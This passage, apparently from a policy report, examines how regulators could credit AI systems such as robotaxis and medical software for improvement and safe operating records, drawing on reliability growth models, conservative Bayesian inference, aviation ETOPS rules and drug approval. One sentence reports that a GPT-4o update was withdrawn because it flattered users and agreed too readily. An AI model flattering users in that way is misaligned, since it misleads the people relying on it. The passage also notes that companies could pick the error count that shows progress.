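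The regulator can also check the formula's forecast, which is about 55 crashes over the next 47 million miles. Without any improvement, the cars would have about 84, a difference that chance would rarely produce. A company that wants an improvement credit could commit to the forecast in advance, and the regulator could set a limit of around 70 crashes, above which the licence lapses.

Such a check is safer than relying on the forecast itself, because a short record leaves b very uncertain. With 30 crashes and a best estimate of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval for b runs from about 0.4 to 0.8. Halving the crash rate could then take from 3 to 32 times the exposure so far. More crashes would narrow the range, but a regulator would probably not want to wait for them.

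### When improvement stops

The power law also implies that the failure rate keeps falling for as long as testing continues, but real programmes often run out of faults that anyone can find or fix. In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, Jones examined 14 sets of failure times, mostly from military handbooks. In four, the failure rate ended at two to five times its starting level. Nine fitted a pattern of rapid improvement over the first few failures (six on average), followed by a constant rate. Jones calculates the starting rate from the time of the first failure, which depends partly on luck, so some of the apparent improvement may be due to chance.

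One of the 14 is the set of 56 failures that Crow used to illustrate the power law. A Duane curve fitted to it gives b = 0.72, which implies that 12 times as much testing would halve the failure rate. Jones finds that the rate stayed roughly constant after the seventh failure. If so, no amount of further testing of that kind would halve it. A regulator could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same record about whether more testing would halve the failure rate, depending on which curve it used.

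The National Research Council panel accepted using the models to plan how much testing a weapon system would need and, if their assumptions held, to track its reliability during development. It did not support using them to forecast reliability without comprehensive validation, which it expected to show that they usually fail beyond the very near future. It described weapon programmes whose first test produced more failures than planners had expected in all of development, and called this "a too common outcome".

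One of the panel's main objections was that the models leave out test conditions. If engineers test a system in the cold, fix what breaks and then test it in the heat, it may fail more often even though it has fewer faults. For this reason, ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, a page from a software maker's manual, describes Crow's model as a way to track reliability within a test phase, not across phases. A robotaxi company effectively starts a new phase when it removes the safety driver, enters a snowy city or begins to use freeways. These changes also require a regulator's permission, so the forecast is weakest for the decisions where the regulator most needs it.

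### Bishop's case for releasing imperfect software

Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, makes the most direct argument for taking future fixes into account before release. Testing can usually show only that software fails less than once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours, but the target for a critical aircraft function is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Bishop suggests closing part of this gap by counting accidents over the life of the whole fleet. A software fault, unlike a worn part, can cause only a limited number of failures if engineers remove it from every copy once they have seen it.

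Let f be the chance that engineers successfully fix a fault after any one appearance. The fault then appears 1/f times on average before it is gone. With N dangerous faults, and a chance c that a failure becomes an accident, the expected number of accidents over the fleet's lifetime is at most

A = N × c / f

Suppose a system has 5 dangerous faults, engineers fix a fault 90% of the time after each appearance, and 1% of failures become accidents. On average, the faults cause 5/0.9, or about 5.6, failures in total, so the expected number of accidents is about 0.06. The system would probably never have an accident.

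The formula does not include the failure rate. A fault that appears once in a thousand hours eventually causes as many failures as one that appears once in a million hours, because engineers fix both after about one appearance. Bishop (2016) briefly restated this argument on an engineers' mailing list, in *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*, and wrote that the initial failure rate is therefore "not particularly significant" in the long term. He said this holds if dangerous faults are few, engineers are likely to fix them once they appear, and the wider system has some fallback to prevent disaster.

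His own example, an aircraft system with one dangerous fault, has a less favourable fix rate than the one above. It is only 10%, because investigators must reconstruct each incident from flight recordings. The chance that a failure becomes an accident is 1 in 1,000, because pilots and backup systems usually cope. If airlines ground the fleet after each failure until the repair attempt ends, the bound is 10 failures and 0.01 accidents. If they keep flying and each repair takes three months, the bound rises to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents. Over five years of sales, that comes to about 1.3 accidents per billion hours, compared with 100 if the fault were never fixed.

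A regulator who accepted this argument would be giving a large improvement credit. Bishop acknowledges that certification bodies do not accept it and that early users could face a greater risk than later ones. He suggests using it more modestly, to back up a claim that the critical parts of the software have no dangerous faults. If that claim were wrong, an accident would still be unlikely.

### Bishop's conditions applied to machine learning

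The bound is only as reliable as its inputs. The table changes one assumption of the five-fault example at a time.

| Assumption changed | Expected accidents |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| 500 dangerous faults instead of 5 | 5.6 |
| Engineers fix 10% of faults after each appearance instead of 90% | 0.5 |
| 10% of failures become accidents instead of 1% | 0.6 |
| Each fault appears ten more times while engineers prepare the fix | 0.6 |
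| Each successful fix introduces half a new dangerous fault on average | 0.11 |

Driverless cars probably fail the first condition. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that misjudged an articulated bus, and they think there may be a very large number of such rare hazards. Bishop's formula treats every fault as certain to appear eventually, so it overstates the harm from hazards too rare to arise during the system's life. But if a company cannot list the hazards, it cannot estimate N, and the regulator has no bound to rely on.

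The fix rate depends on both diagnosis and repair. A robotaxi records far more about an incident than most software does, so engineers may diagnose faults more reliably than Bishop assumed for aircraft. Repair is harder if it means retraining. Bishop also assumes that fixes do not introduce new faults. If each successful fix introduces g new dangerous faults on average, the total number of faults grows from N to N/(1 − g). The total doubles at g = 0.5, and at g = 1 the bound disappears because engineers create faults as fast as they remove them.

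The speed of repair matters more for a large fleet. If a fault appears once in 100,000 miles and the fleet covers a million miles a week, a week's delay in fixing it means about ten more failures. The company can avoid these by taking its cars off the road until the fix is ready, but if it has paying customers, it will want to do so only for the most serious faults.

Whether there is a fallback depends on how people use the product. A radiologist who reads every scan after the software will catch many of its misses. If the software reads scans on its own, as in the example at the start, each missed bleed is itself a harm, and c is close to 1 for findings that need urgent treatment. Removing the human often brings most of the commercial benefit of automation, but it also removes much of the fallback.

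Bishop's argument suits a narrow system with a known list of dangerous failures, a human or mechanical backup, and a small fleet that its operator can stop. It gives much less support to a driverless fleet in a large city, or to a general-purpose model with millions of users and no agreed list of dangerous faults.

### What Waymo's disengagements showed

California requires companies to report each disengagement, meaning a handover of control from a self-driving car to its human test driver. Disengagements happen often enough to fit a growth model to them. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted eight models to the 528 disengagements Waymo reported over 51 months. After each disengagement, they used the record up to that point to forecast the distance to the next, then compared the forecast with the actual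 distance. Because Waymo had reported only monthly totals, they had to place the disengagements at random within each month.

The main test of the models was calibration. In a well-calibrated model, for example, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Most of the models failed this test because their forecasts were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. The Goel-Okumoto model gave the most optimistic forecasts and the Littlewood-Verrall model some of the most pessimistic. The Musa-Okumoto model, a later, related model in which improvement continues but keeps slowing, was the best calibrated.

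Zhao and colleagues then corrected each model for its own past errors. The correction removed most of the bias from most models and brought their forecasts closer together, though it made the Musa-Okumoto model slightly worse. By the end of the record, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. At that rate, a company would expect about nine disengagements in another 100,000 miles of testing.

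The researchers recommend the method for this sort of planning but reject it for judging safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a longer paper by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), explains that disengagements do not measure danger. A nervous driver may take over when the car would have coped, or because the ride is uncomfortable, and sometimes neither car nor driver detects a hazard that passes without harm. As the software improves, drivers may also trust it more and pay less attention, so disengagements could fall partly because drivers miss more mistakes. And if regulators treat the number as a safety score, companies have a reason to reduce disengagements without making the cars safer.

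A falling trend also does not show that the latest update was an improvement. The regulator is licensing the current version, but a growth model forecasts its performance from the record of earlier ones. If the new version is much worse, the forecast will not change until failures start to occur. Disengagements would occur within a few thousand miles, but injury crashes would take far longer. Waymo has about one injury crash per 1.5 million miles, so if an update tripled the rate, the first crash would come after 500,000 miles on average. That crash would be weak evidence that the update made the system worse, because the old version had a 28% chance of at least one crash over the same distance.

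Zhao and colleagues see a way to use such forecasts in a safety argument. A regulator could treat one as a prior belief, which later driving would strengthen or weaken, in a cautious form of statistics called conservative Bayesian inference. First, someone would have to remove the needless handovers from the record and add the hazards that everyone missed. The model would also have to be well calibrated at very high levels of confidence, which researchers have seldom checked. Checking this is hard even with Waymo's long record. In 528 forecasts, a model that is right 99% of the time should be wrong about five times, which is too few errors to distinguish it reliably from a model that is right 98% of the time.

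### Two readings of the same trend

Later studies show how much the choice of method can matter. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) examined disengagements at four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. The best-fitting curve differed between companies. For Zoox, it was a constant rate of about 0.6 disengagements per thousand miles, which means no improvement. The other three companies improved, and Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 to about 0.05 per thousand miles.

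Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalyzed the same records using a simpler model based on monthly totals. They estimated that Waymo's rate fell by 2% a month, or about 40% over the two years, close to the earlier result. But Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as chance alone would produce. After allowing for this, they could not distinguish the trend from zero, and their margin of error ran from a fall of 5% a month to a rise of 1%. They conclude that the honest response was to keep monitoring and not to report progress. Cruise's rate showed a clear fall of 7% a month.

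Later events are a reason not to use such trends to decide who gets a licence. On these figures, a regulator in 2019 would have had good evidence of improvement at Cruise and no firm evidence of it at Waymo. Four years later Cruise had the accident that led to the end of its robotaxi business, while Waymo went on to have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Two companies are too few to prove anything, and they tested on different streets. Waymo's disengagement rate was also lower than Cruise's for most of the period, which may have been more useful to know than the trend. A company that starts from a poor level has more room to improve, so a regulator who rewards fast improvement may favour the less safe system.

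### Whether retraining removes a fault

The simpler growth models and Bishop's formula assume that a successful repair removes a fault for good. This is often roughly true of ordinary software. An engineer changes the faulty lines and checks that the same input no longer causes the failure, and most of the program stays the same.

Engineers cannot fix a neural network by removing a faulty line of code, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, most of which affect many kinds of input. If a network has failed to recognise the back half of an articulated bus, engineers can retrain it on more pictures of such buses, but retraining may also change how it responds to lorries, trams and trailers. The network will also never receive exactly the same picture again, so the engineers have to test it on many new pictures of articulated buses and estimate how often it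 still fails.

A fix of this kind makes a failure less frequent but may not eliminate it. The National Research Council describes a family of growth models that account for this with a "fix effectiveness factor", the share of a failure's rate that a fix removes. If a failure happened ten times per million miles and the factor is 0.7, it will happen three times per million miles after the fix. In weapon programmes the factor often came from expert judgement, and the panel warned that this limits how much the resulting forecast should be trusted. For AI, a regulator could ask the company to measure the factor on cases that its engineers did not use for retraining.

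Retraining can make a system worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's tests before release had looked good. Pan and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Faddi and colleagues, who repeatedly attacked an image classifier with altered pictures and retrained it. The classifier's accuracy could fall as well as recover during this process.

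Whether a growth model shows improvement also depends on which errors count as failures, as the sepsis model that Afdideh and colleagues retrained on contaminated records illustrates. If 1,000 of every 10,000 patients had sepsis, the first version would miss 277 of them and raise 603 false alarms, while the later version would miss 298 and raise 450. Total errors would fall by 15%, so a growth model fitted to all errors would show an improvement, but one fitted only to missed cases would show an 8% rise in failures. A company free to choose between the two counts could report whichever one shows progress.

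Retraining may still lower the failure rate on average over a long series of updates. The Littlewood-Verrall model allows for repairs that sometimes make a system less reliable. But licensing is difficult because the average effect of past updates is weak evidence about the next one, especially if it involves a new design or much more training data. Zhao and colleagues write that a trend could support a safety claim if there were sound evidence that every update makes the system more reliable, but they think such an argument does not yet exist and may not be feasible. They suggest that large simulated tests before each release, and a growing library of old failures to test each version against, might help make such an argument possible.

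Some repairs to AI systems resemble ordinary software fixes. Pan and colleagues count a stricter rule about what a system may do as a repair, alongside retraining. A company whose cars have blocked fire engines might add a rule that keeps them off any street with an active emergency call. Engineers can inspect such a rule, test it separately and predict most of its effects. It may lengthen journeys, but it is much less likely than retraining to change how the car recognises a cyclist. A forecast of improvement is therefore more believable when it is based on fixes of this kind than on another round of training.

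Pan and colleagues recommend treating every retraining as a repair that might have failed. The company would number each version, test it independently and compare failures per unit of exposure before and after the change. They add that failure counts are misleading without exposure data, since a fleet that doubles its mileage may have more failures even if it is getting safer. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, report that companies usually keep reliability data private, which helps explain why researchers so often use California's disengagement records.

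Even with full data, the comparison works only for common failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an update cut a failure rate by 20%, a company needs about 350 failures under the old version and equal exposure under the new one. A large hospital network might collect that many false alarms in weeks. For injury crashes at Waymo's rate, the comparison would take more than 500 million miles with each version, and Waymo had driven 271 million in total by the end of June 2026. A regulator judging whether an update made the cars safer therefore has to rely largely on simulation and near misses, and needs separate evidence that these track real harm.

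## What safe operation proves, and what an update does to the proof

Even Waymo's record is too short to give a separate result for deaths. A regulator who wanted proof about deaths before licensing a car would have to wait for an enormous number of miles. An evidence credit lets the car carry passengers in the meantime. The right size for that credit depends on what a record of safe operation can prove and how much of the record still counts after the software changes.

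### Why testing cannot prove very low failure rates

In 2013, US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A driverless car exactly that dangerous would have a 34% chance of driving 100 million miles without killing anyone, so a clean record of that length would be weak evidence of safety. The chance falls to 5% at 275 million miles. In 2016, Kalra and her RAND colleague Susan Paddock published 275 million miles as the distance a car must drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as the average driver. Waymo's whole driverless record is slightly shorter than that after years of carrying passengers, and no company could drive that far as a test before release.

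As a rule of thumb, ruling out a failure rate of one in N takes about 3N units of exposure without a failure. For the aircraft target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, that means three billion hours, or a thousand aircraft flying non-stop for about 340 years. Western aviation regulators therefore accept evidence that the maker followed demanding design and checking practices, instead of asking for statistical proof that a design is free of faults that could cause such a failure, according to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of good practice and independent checks that include statistical testing, but usually for systems with less extreme targets, because other layers of protection back them up.

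### Conservative Bayesian inference

A regulator usually knows something about a car before it drives on public roads. Bayesian statistics combines that knowledge with the driving record. It starts from a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and uses the record to revise those probabilities. But nobody can justify an exact probability for every rate, so assessors tend to choose a prior that is mathematically convenient. When the record contains few or no failures, that arbitrary choice can determine the result.

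Conservative Bayesian inference, developed largely at City, University of London, avoids this by requiring the assessor to state only a belief they can defend. The assessor then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable conclusion.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the RAND problem. In their example, the assessor is 90% sure that a car is at least a hundred times safer than the average driver, perhaps because it has a simple emergency-stop system that engineers have checked separately. The worst prior consistent with that belief puts 90% probability on the car being exactly a hundred times safer and 10% on it being slightly more dangerous than the average driver. An unsafe car is most likely to pass the test if it is only slightly unsafe.

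The odds that the car is safe enough therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each mile without a death raises the odds a little, because the safer car was more likely to complete it. If p is the human death rate per mile, e the rate of the safer car and n the number of miles, the requirement is

9 × exp[(p − e) × n] ≥ 19

which gives n = 69 million miles. Over that distance, the safer car would have a 99% chance of causing no death and the unsafe one a 47% chance, so the clean record roughly doubles the odds.

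The required distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million entirely because of the prior belief. Driving those 69 million miles raises confidence only from 90% to 95%. An assessor who began only 10% sure that the car was a hundred times safer would need 476 million miles, more than RAND's method requires. A company that asks for a licence on the shorter record is mostly asking the regulator to trust its engineering, so the regulator should examine the argument for the initial 90% confidence at least as closely as the driving record.

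If the car caused one death after those 69 million miles, the total needed for the same claim would rise to more than 1.5 billion. The increase comes partly from the worst-case reasoning. Zhao and colleagues assume only that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, so after a death, the least favourable prior is one in which a safe car is nearly perfect. Under that prior, the death is almost impossible to explain unless the car is unsafe. An assessor who could defend a more realistic limit would need fewer miles.

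A prior that is cautious for one question also may not be cautious for another. The worst prior for "Is the death rate below the human average?" differs from the worst prior for "What death rate should we expect?", and Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other gives answers that are too optimistic. A record with too little detail can also make answers too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a car should brake. In their example, the monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions, two of them needless interventions and two failures to intervene. If the log records only "four errors", an assessor who tries to use it cautiously may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

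### The risk in early use

On the first day of service there is no record at all, and the risk to the public depends largely on the chance that the safety claim is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give a simple upper limit. Suppose the maker of a new aircraft claims that the probability of a catastrophic failure is at most one in a billion per flight. The regulator is 99% sure of the claim and believes that, if it is wrong, the probability is still no worse than one in a thousand. The chance of disaster on the next flight is then at most

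0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. If the maker did more analysis and claimed one in a trillion with the same 99% confidence, the limit would not noticeably change. Reducing the doubt from 1% to 0.1% would cut it tenfold.

Accident-free flights lower the limit because they make the highest accident rates less credible. By the same method, about 37,000 such flights would lower it to one in 10 million. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each making four flights a day, would complete that many in about three months. Keeping a new fleet small at first therefore limits how many people travel while doubt about its safety is greatest.

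A maker can also reduce the early risk with a backup claim. If it could show that the failure probability would be at most one in 100,000 even if its main argument failed, the limit in the example would start at about one in 10 million instead of one in 100,000. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, points out that regulators like to see backup claims even though these would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, and thinks the regulators are right. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, find that evidence for even modest backup claims improves the limit in early operation. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a recent case in which an accepted safety claim proved wrong.

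For general-purpose AI, developers often leave out the numbers this calculation needs. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) observes that safety cases generally make yes-or-no claims, such as that deploying a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A decision-maker also needs to know how likely the claim is to be true. If a developer is 95% sure of the claim but cannot say how bad things could be if it is false, the regulator has no basis for putting the chance of unacceptable risk below 5%.

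### Confidence bootstrapping

Because nobody can prove a tiny failure rate in advance, Bishop and his colleagues suggest a more modest goal. A regulator deciding whether to extend a licence for a year mainly needs to know how likely the system is to get through that year without a mishap, meaning an accident or other dangerous failure caused by its design. In what they call "confidence bootstrapping", the regulator allows limited operation, uses the mishap-free record to justify more, and repeats. The *confidence horizon* is how much future operation the record supports at the required level of confidence.

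Imagine self-driving lorries in a mine that have completed 10,000 trips without a mishap. Before they started, the regulator was 90% sure that their software had no dangerous faults at all. If it has none, it will never cause a mishap. If it has some, it causes one with an unknown probability q on each trip. With P for the prior belief of 90%, the chance of a clean future given the clean past is

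[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(past + future)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^past]

The regulator does not know q, so it uses the value that gives the lowest chance of avoiding a mishap. For the next 50,000 trips, that value corresponds to a fault that causes one mishap in about 27,000 trips. Such a fault had a 69% chance of staying hidden so far, but has an 84% chance of appearing in the next 50,000 trips. Even in this worst case, the lorries have a 94% chance of completing those trips without a mishap. A clean record of any length therefore supports 94% confidence that the lorries will complete five times as many further trips without a mishap.

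A regulator can use the method to set the cap on trips in a licence that widens with evidence. If the next 50,000 trips pass without a mishap, the clean record would be 60,000 trips long, and the regulator could allow 300,000 more. The chance of a mishap at some stage never exceeds the original 10% doubt that the software is faultless, however many stages there are. But the guarantee depends heavily on that starting belief, since 90% confidence in faultless software already implies at least a 90% chance of never having a mishap, and the record contributes the other four percentage points.

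A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If a factory adds lorries at a steady rate, the total number of trips grows with the square of time. With k for the permitted multiple of past operation, t for the time so far and h for the horizon in calendar time,

(t + h)² = (k + 1) × t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t

With k = 5, h is about 1.45t, so a year without mishaps covers the next 17 months instead of the next five years. Faster expansion shortens this horizon further. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a maker opens a second identical production line after five years, which cuts the horizon from 7.2 years to 5.8. The table shows how much prior belief in faultless software the regulator needs for different horizons.

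| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Calendar time covered if the fleet grows steadily, as a multiple of time so far | Prior belief needed for 95% confidence | Prior belief needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.32 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 1.45 | 92% | 98% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 82% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 50% | 86% |

A sceptical regulator can therefore still use the method if it approves only a short period of operation at a time. A regulator that is only 50% sure of the software can have 95% confidence in a further period of operation one-fifth as long as the record so far.

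The method assumes, among other things, that the software might have no dangerous faults at all. Bishop and colleagues find this plausible for a vehicle with a simple task in a closed site, but not for a car on public roads. For the car, they instead use a belief that accidents are very rare, an approximation that works for a short time. In their example, a regulator is 80% sure that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no mishaps during testing. One car drives for the first month, three cars for the second, and nine for the third. After these 13 car-months, the nine cars may continue for about 4.3 months. The approximation holds for roughly the first million kilometres of testing.

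The starting belief can also be badly wrong, even for expensive and carefully checked software. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

The argument holds only if future use resembles past use, so summer driving is little evidence of safety in winter, and a single test car cannot sample every region where a fleet will operate. Someone must also notice every mishap, which does not always happen with AI. One mishap ends the argument, because it proves that the software has a fault. Ending it there is reasonable early on, but even an acceptably safe car will have an accident eventually, and a large fleet may have one soon. If the acceptable rate is one accident in 100 million kilometres, an acceptable fleet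 has about a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish such bad luck from an unsafe design.

### What an update does to the record

The calculations so far also assume that the system stays the same. How much of the record still counts after an update depends on how sure the regulator can be that the update did not make the system less safe.

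Suppose the car that needed 69 million miles without a death has completed them, and the company then releases a new version. The table shows how many more miles Zhao and colleagues found the new version would need, also without a death, to support the same claim with 95% confidence. The last column, calculated from their formula, shows how many it would need if the regulator ignored the old record.

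| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed | New miles needed without the old record |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 69 million |
| 99% | 19 million | about 80 million |
| 80% | about 170 million | about 190 million |

With 99% confidence in the update, the old record saves about 60 million miles. With 80% confidence, it saves only about 20 million.

In the last row, the new version needs 170 million miles on top of a good record, while the original needed 69 million with no record, even though the new version is probably at least as safe. It needs more miles because the regulator starts with less confidence in it. The regulator was 90% sure that the original was a hundred times safer than a human driver, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the original. In the worst case, the 10% doubt about the original and the 20% doubt about the update add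 up, leaving 70% confidence that the new version meets the goal. If engineers could defend 90% confidence in the new version directly, testing it from scratch would also take only 69 million miles.

Zhao and colleagues also found that, past a certain point, more safe driving by the old version reduces confidence in the new one. An extremely long clean record shows that the old version was extremely safe. That makes it harder for any replacement to be as safe, so the new version is more likely to be worse.

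*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) traces this effect to exactly what the regulator believes about the new version. If the regulator believes only that systems built by the new method are usually safer than those built by the old one, this particular old system may still have been unusually good. A stronger belief is that this change makes the system no less safe, however safe it was before. Adding an independent emergency brake to an existing car is a change of this kind, because the brake should remove some failures and leave the rest as they were. With this stronger belief, the paradox disappears, and more safe driving by the old version always strengthens the case for the new one.

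If engineers are 93% sure that an update does no harm, however, even an endless clean record for the old version cannot raise confidence in the new version above 93% until the new version has its own record. In the car example, the new version would need to drive another 33 million miles to reach 95%.

The side effects of retraining a neural network, unlike those of adding a brake, are hard to predict. A company could try to use its history of updates to support 99% confidence that a new one is harmless, but it would need about 300 in a row with no harmful ones to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% do harm, and it would have to know which ones had done harm. Doubt also accumulates with each update, so ten updates that are each 99% likely to be harmless have only about a 90% chance of all being harmless if the risks are independent. A fleet that drives 10 million miles a month would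 need about two months to complete the 19 million miles, so a company that updates its software every month would always replace a version before it had driven that far.

One partial solution is to update a car's driving software more often than its safety system. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety system, built without machine learning, might keep the overall accident rate roughly constant while the driving software changes. The regulator could then treat the car's record across updates as evidence about one system. But they call this only a first approximation, because new driving software makes new mistakes, which the safety system may not catch as reliably as it caught the old ones.

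*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates how much old evidence counts after conditions change. Its example is a car that has driven safely through a winter and continues into summer in the same city. Dangerous conditions make up 14% of winter driving situations and 9% of summer ones, which the paper uses to justify 90% confidence that summer is no worse. In this example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones, even though the car is identical and the new conditions are probably easier. The paper leaves software updates to future work. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) does cover changes to the system. It finds that the old record contributes most while experience with the new version is still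 limited, which is when a regulator has to decide whether to allow the update.

### How twin-engine airliners earned longer routes

Aviation regulators have long widened permissions as evidence comes in. A 1953 US rule required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport, measured at one-engine speed, which ruled out many direct ocean routes. As jet engines became more reliable, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), began to allow exceptions under a programme called ETOPS, now short for "extended operations". The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) describes how the limit rose to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988, with 207 allowed in parts of the North Pacific from 2000.

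An airline's permission depends partly on how often that aircraft type's engines shut down in flight. Under the current rules in FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the world fleet of a given aircraft-engine combination normally has to accumulate at least 250,000 engine-hours and meet one of these thresholds.

| Permitted distance from an airport | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|
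| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 |

These thresholds make it possible to estimate the chance of a very rare disaster. Suppose each engine shuts down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours. On a ten-hour flight, the chance that one of the two engines shuts down is about 1 in 2,500. The chance that the other then fails during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 42 million flights. Proving that figure directly would take around 125 million flights, but a fleet at the threshold has about five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours, which is enough for a rough estimate. The aircraft can land safely after a single shutdown, so this evidence usually accumulates without anyone being hurt. The estimated chance of losing both engines would be too low if a single cause, such as the same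 maintenance mistake on each, could stop both.

The 120-minute threshold also includes an improvement credit. A fleet with 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours can qualify only if the maker lists corrective actions that would lower the rate to 0.02. The FAA thus gives credit for specific repairs to known causes, not for a general trend. Under the guidance in force before 2007, an aircraft and engine combination approved on this basis could become eligible for 180 minutes after a year in service at 120, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007). The FAA also monitors the worldwide shutdown rate after approval. If the rate rises above the target, the agency asks the makers what they are doing about it, and it can order repairs or withdraw the permission.

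Twin-engine flights under the programme grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. The FAA attributes much of the improvement to its requirements, though engines might have improved without them.

Driverless cars have no equally good counterpart to the engine shutdown. A useful substitute would have to be frequent enough to measure, usually harmless, and linked to serious accidents in a way that engineers understand. Disengagements meet only the first two conditions. General-purpose models pose a further difficulty because their harms take so many forms that no single kind of warning event could represent them all.

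Boeing, by contrast, wanted the 777 approved for 180-minute routes from the day it entered service, before it had any service record. FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) set five requirements in place of that record. Boeing had to design the engines to avoid shutdowns, fix the causes of shutdowns on earlier aircraft, and complete long tests, including 3,000 cycles on an engine and 1,000 simulated airline flights. Failures during testing could be no more frequent or serious than on aircraft already approved for 180 minutes. Boeing also had to fix every relevant problem found in testing and promptly report any that appeared later. The 777 won approval in 1995, before it entered commercial service, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing Gets Critical Boost For Its Two-Engine 777 Jet* reported.

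The test flights could not have proved the required shutdown rate by themselves. Even if each of the 1,000 flights had lasted five hours, they would have provided only 10,000 engine-hours. Engines that shut down five times as often as the 180-minute threshold allowed would have had a 37% chance of completing them without a shutdown. The FAA relied on its experience with aircraft it had already evaluated. On those, 99% of the problems that led to shutdowns had appeared within 3,000 cycles, so it expected a test of that length to reveal nearly all the causes.

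Others wanted a service record too. One respondent to the FAA's proposal suggested starting at 120 minutes and allowing 180 only after 20,000 engine-hours in service for engines based on existing technology, or 50,000 for new designs. According to Norris, European regulators also said they would allow no more than 120 minutes at first, and wanted 50,000 engine-hours in service before allowing 180 for the version with General Electric engines. The FAA and the European regulators had the same test results but disagreed about how large an evidence credit to give.

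The FAA later made early approval a standard option and added an intermediate one that requires 15,000 engine-hours in service and most of the early-approval tests. It still grants permission for the longest flights in stages. When Boeing offered 777 routes of up to 330 minutes in 2011, an airline first had to fly for a year at 240, according to AIN's *Boeing To Offer up to 330-Minute ETOPS on 777* (2011). An AI developer seeking early approval on the same grounds would need records of how earlier, similar systems had failed and how long their faults took to appear. The developer of a new kind of model trained by a new method would have no such records, and so would have a stronger case for starting with limited use.

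## Conditional drug approval and the enforcement of promised studies

Drug regulators have given evidence credits for more than thirty years. Under *conditional approval*, a company may sell a medicine on incomplete evidence if it promises to supply the rest, and the regulator can still withdraw the medicine. Researchers have since followed up on hundreds of these promises, which nobody can yet do for AI licences.

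### How conditional approval works

The US version, *accelerated approval*, dates from 1992, when people with AIDS were dying while promising drugs went through lengthy trials. Drugs qualify if they treat a serious condition and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company must still run trials before approval, but these may measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as a laboratory result or a scan, instead of how patients feel, function or survive. A trial can show within months that a cancer drug shrinks tumours, but it may take years to show that patients live longer.

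Some surrogates are well proven. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) gives the example of lowering LDL cholesterol, which the FDA accepts as evidence for ordinary approval because it reliably predicts a lower risk of heart attacks and similar events. For accelerated approval, a surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. That prediction can fail even if the surrogate and the outcome usually go together. Patients with smaller tumours may live longer on average, but a toxic drug can shrink tumours without lengthening lives. The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it seemed to delay the cancer's growth. Four later trials failed to confirm a benefit, partly because the treatment itself caused deaths, and the FDA withdrew that approval in 2011.

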